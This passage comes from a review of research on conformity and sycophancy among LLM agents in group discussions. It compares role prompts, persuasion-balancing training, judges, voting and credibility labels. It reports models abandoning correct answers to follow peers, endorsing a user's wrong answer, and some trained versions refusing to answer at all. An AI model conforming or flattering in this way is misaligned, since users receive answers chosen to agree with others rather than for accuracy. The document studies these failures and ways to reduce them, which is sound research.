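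The study also tested a follow-up message that asked the model to double-check its answer. With this message, the share of correct answers that Llama3-70B abandoned under the influence of trusted peers fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. For Qwen2-72B the share rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model tended to drop its own answer for the majority's when it reconsidered. A developer who tested the message only on Llama and then used it with a Qwen group would have made that group more conformist.

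Llama's improvement may have little to do with peers. The original prompt asked for the answer "without any other information", while the request to double-check allowed the model to reason. Hao and colleagues showed that a request to reconsider changes many answers even when no peers are present. The experiment lacked a control in which the model double-checks its answer without having read anyone else's.

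Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, assigned roles to whole groups. They wrote eight prompts that ranged from a troublemaker, who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a peacemaker, who seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Pairs of agents running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B then debated under every combination of roles. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA:

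| Pair | No roles | Worst roles | Best roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, so both pairs did worse than Qwen alone even with the best roles. Luck also contributed to the best roles' scores, since Yao and colleagues chose them from dozens of combinations by their scores on the same questions. Roles mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations differed by 5.9 points.

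Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. This mix was often the best arrangement, but Qwen and Llama did best on CommonsenseQA with two troublemakers. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is more consistent.

### Resisting wrong peers and right ones

A prompt that makes an agent ignore bad advice may make it ignore good advice too. Take all the disagreements in which either the agent or its peer is right. Let *R* be the number in which the agent is right and *W* the number in which the peer is. If the agent adopts wrong answers with probability $p_{\text{bad}}$ and right ones with probability $p_{\text{good}}$, the number it gets right after the discussion is

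$$R\,(1-p_{\text{bad}}) + W\,p_{\text{good}}$$

Suppose an agent normally adopts 40% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, and a prompt halves both rates. Whether this helps depends on who was right more often to begin with:

| Agent | Agent right, peer wrong | Peer right, agent wrong | Right afterwards, usual prompt | Right afterwards, resistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than its peers | 60 | 20 | 48 | 54 |
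| Weaker than its peers | 20 | 60 | 48 | 34 |

With the prompt, the stronger agent gives six more correct answers and the weaker one gives fourteen fewer. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that groups became less accurate when a personality prompt made the weaker agents stubborn. A developer who doesn't know which agent is stronger can't tell in advance whether a resistant prompt will help.

BenchForm shows the same trade-off. When all six peers gave the right answer from the start, Llama3-70B corrected 35.9% of the questions it had got wrong alone, and Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1%. The independent personas lowered both rates, which is a loss for a group that wants right answers. Weng and colleagues count the drop as reduced conformity, though they acknowledge that following correct peers can be useful.

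Training can make an agent more selective. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built their training examples as follows:

1. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the script generates several alternative replies, some more accepting or more resistant than others.
2. Each reply earns a point if it gives the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
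3. The script pairs alternative replies to the same message and marks the one with more points as better. A bare "I disagree" can therefore win if it leads to the right answer later.
4. The researchers train a model to prefer the better replies, using equal numbers of examples in which it should resist and in which it should accept.

They also trained versions on only one kind of example. They then tested each version on dialogues in which half the messages argued against a right answer and half against a wrong one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

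| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion left it almost unable to accept corrections. This training also didn't make the 70B model better at keeping right answers, perhaps because some versions learned to refuse to answer at all. The trade-off was clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where resistance rose from 27% to 55% and acceptance fell from 59% to 19%.

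The balanced 70B model improved in both directions, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. In a smaller model with the same training, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the alternative. The other agent's apparent confidence had no significant effect. But this training can only help when the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. It also requires access to the model's weights and questions with known answers.

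These results come from 2024. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) mention later training methods against sycophancy, including reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning and adjustments to particular attention heads. They point out that these methods don't address how sycophancy spreads between agents.

### Changing the discussion instead

An instruction works only if the model follows it, and the GPT-4o jurors apparently didn't. A structural intervention, such as a new voting rule, doesn't depend on compliance in the same way, because the script enforces it.

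Yao and colleagues tested both approaches on the same questions. The best roles raised the accuracy of the Qwen and Llama pair on CommonsenseQA by about one point. Adding a Qwen judge that read the debate and chose one of the answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 86.5%. The judge's role prompt made little difference. Part of the gain probably comes from settling ties, since two agents that still disagree have no majority. With two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, a judge added less than a point. Using a judge also requires an extra reply and lets one agent decide the answer.

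**Independent first answers.** Another simple change is to have every agent answer before it reads another agent's reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found this necessary to get enough disagreement for their training data. Without it, the second model generally adopted the first one's answer, even when it would have answered differently alone. The parallel protocol already works this way, so only sequential discussions need extra replies, one from each agent that would otherwise have read the others first.

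Having models answer independently before a discussion doesn't remove the effect of speaking order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B do this with trivia questions, then take turns discussing them. Their average accuracy after the discussion was 74.8% when the small model went first and 68.7% when the large one did. In Xu's groups, by contrast, the stronger agent did better when it spoke first.

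The difference arises because the order now determines which model responds first to the other's answer. If the large model goes first, it is also the first to read a competing answer and may switch to it. Balanced training of the large model reduced the gap from about six points to two, which an independent first answer alone had not done.

A group can also vote on its agents' first answers without discussing them. The agents never read each other's answers, so they can't influence each other, whatever models they run on. No other intervention covered here removes that influence completely.

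Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured what a group loses by skipping the discussion. The same researchers later ran the anonymous debates described earlier. Here they used groups of five agents on seven tests, which included arithmetic, medicine and common sense:

| Model | One agent | Vote only | Two rounds of debate, then vote | Five rounds, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
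| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting alone did best on average, but Qwen's difference came from a single test. On arithmetic, the Qwen group scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without that test, it averaged 73.2% with a vote and 73.4% after debate, effectively a tie. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate did slightly better than voting. Together, these results suggest that discussion adds little on questions of this kind.

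Choi and colleagues explain this with the model of belief they also used for anonymous debates. In that model, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. Suppose five agents choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right about 68% of the time. If the agents debate until they all agree, each still has a 60% chance of being right. But all five votes are now the same, so the majority is also right 60% of the time, no more often than a single agent.

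More conformity can improve a debate's accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested two rules. One required agents that agreed with the last round's majority to keep their answers, and the other gave each agent a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Each rule raised the Qwen group's accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, slightly below the accuracy of voting without debate. The rules seem to have helped by making the debate more like a vote.

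They also tested a rule that froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which can't be done in practice because it requires knowing which answers are correct. Accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds. Part of that gain comes from freezing lucky guesses, but the result suggests that agents in ordinary debates give many correct answers and then abandon them.

Voting also takes less computation than debate. Five agents need five replies for a vote and fifteen for a vote after two rounds of debate, with longer prompts in the later rounds. The main drawback of voting is that agents can't correct one another or combine what they know. If each agent holds a different fact, as in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, no first answer can draw on all of them. A vote also doesn't correct any leaning that the agents share, and it isn't much use for essays or plans, where no two answers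 are the same. When Choi and colleagues tested news summaries, they had no straightforward way to hold a vote.

**Credibility labels.** Kasprova and colleagues kept the discussion but told agents how much to trust one another. In every case, a user gave a wrong answer to an MMLU question, and six Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether it was correct. The models first answered separately and then revised their judgments over several rounds.

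To make the labels, the researchers tested each model alone on a different set of questions. They measured, for example, how often a model endorsed the user's wrong answer after choosing another answer itself. During the discussion, each agent saw its peers' latest judgments with labels ranging from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The majority's accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than in a discussion without labels, and the smallest Llama model improved by 22 points. On 15 new subjects, the majority gained about 14 points.

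The labels change what agents see, but they do so through text in the prompt, so they share some of the weaknesses of an instruction. The accompanying explanation said that sycophantic agents were likely to "validate the user's incorrect stance", which may have led agents to suspect that the user was wrong again. Random labels with similar wording also reduced sycophancy somewhat, though generally less than the real ones. Some of the 10.5 points may therefore come from the warning rather than from information about particular peers.

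The labels did shift influence between agents, but not simply towards the most capable. Whenever an agent changed its judgment, Kasprova and colleagues counted the agents whose previous judgment matched its new one. Llama-8B's average share of these matches fell from about 20% to 15%, while the share for Qwen-3B, one of the two smallest models, rose from 18% to 22%. The share for Qwen-32B, the largest model, hardly changed. These counts are only a rough measure of influence, because there were two possible judgments, so an agent that changed its mind matched everyone who had held the other one.

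In a conference poster, Kasprova and colleagues describe the method as an easy fix that takes "a few lines of prompt". But a developer also has to test every model beforehand on questions where the user is known to be wrong, and perhaps again whenever a model changes. A bigger uncertainty is how well the method works when the user is right, because an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100% in this experiment. If the labels mainly make agents more willing to contradict the user, they would lower accuracy on questions the user got right.
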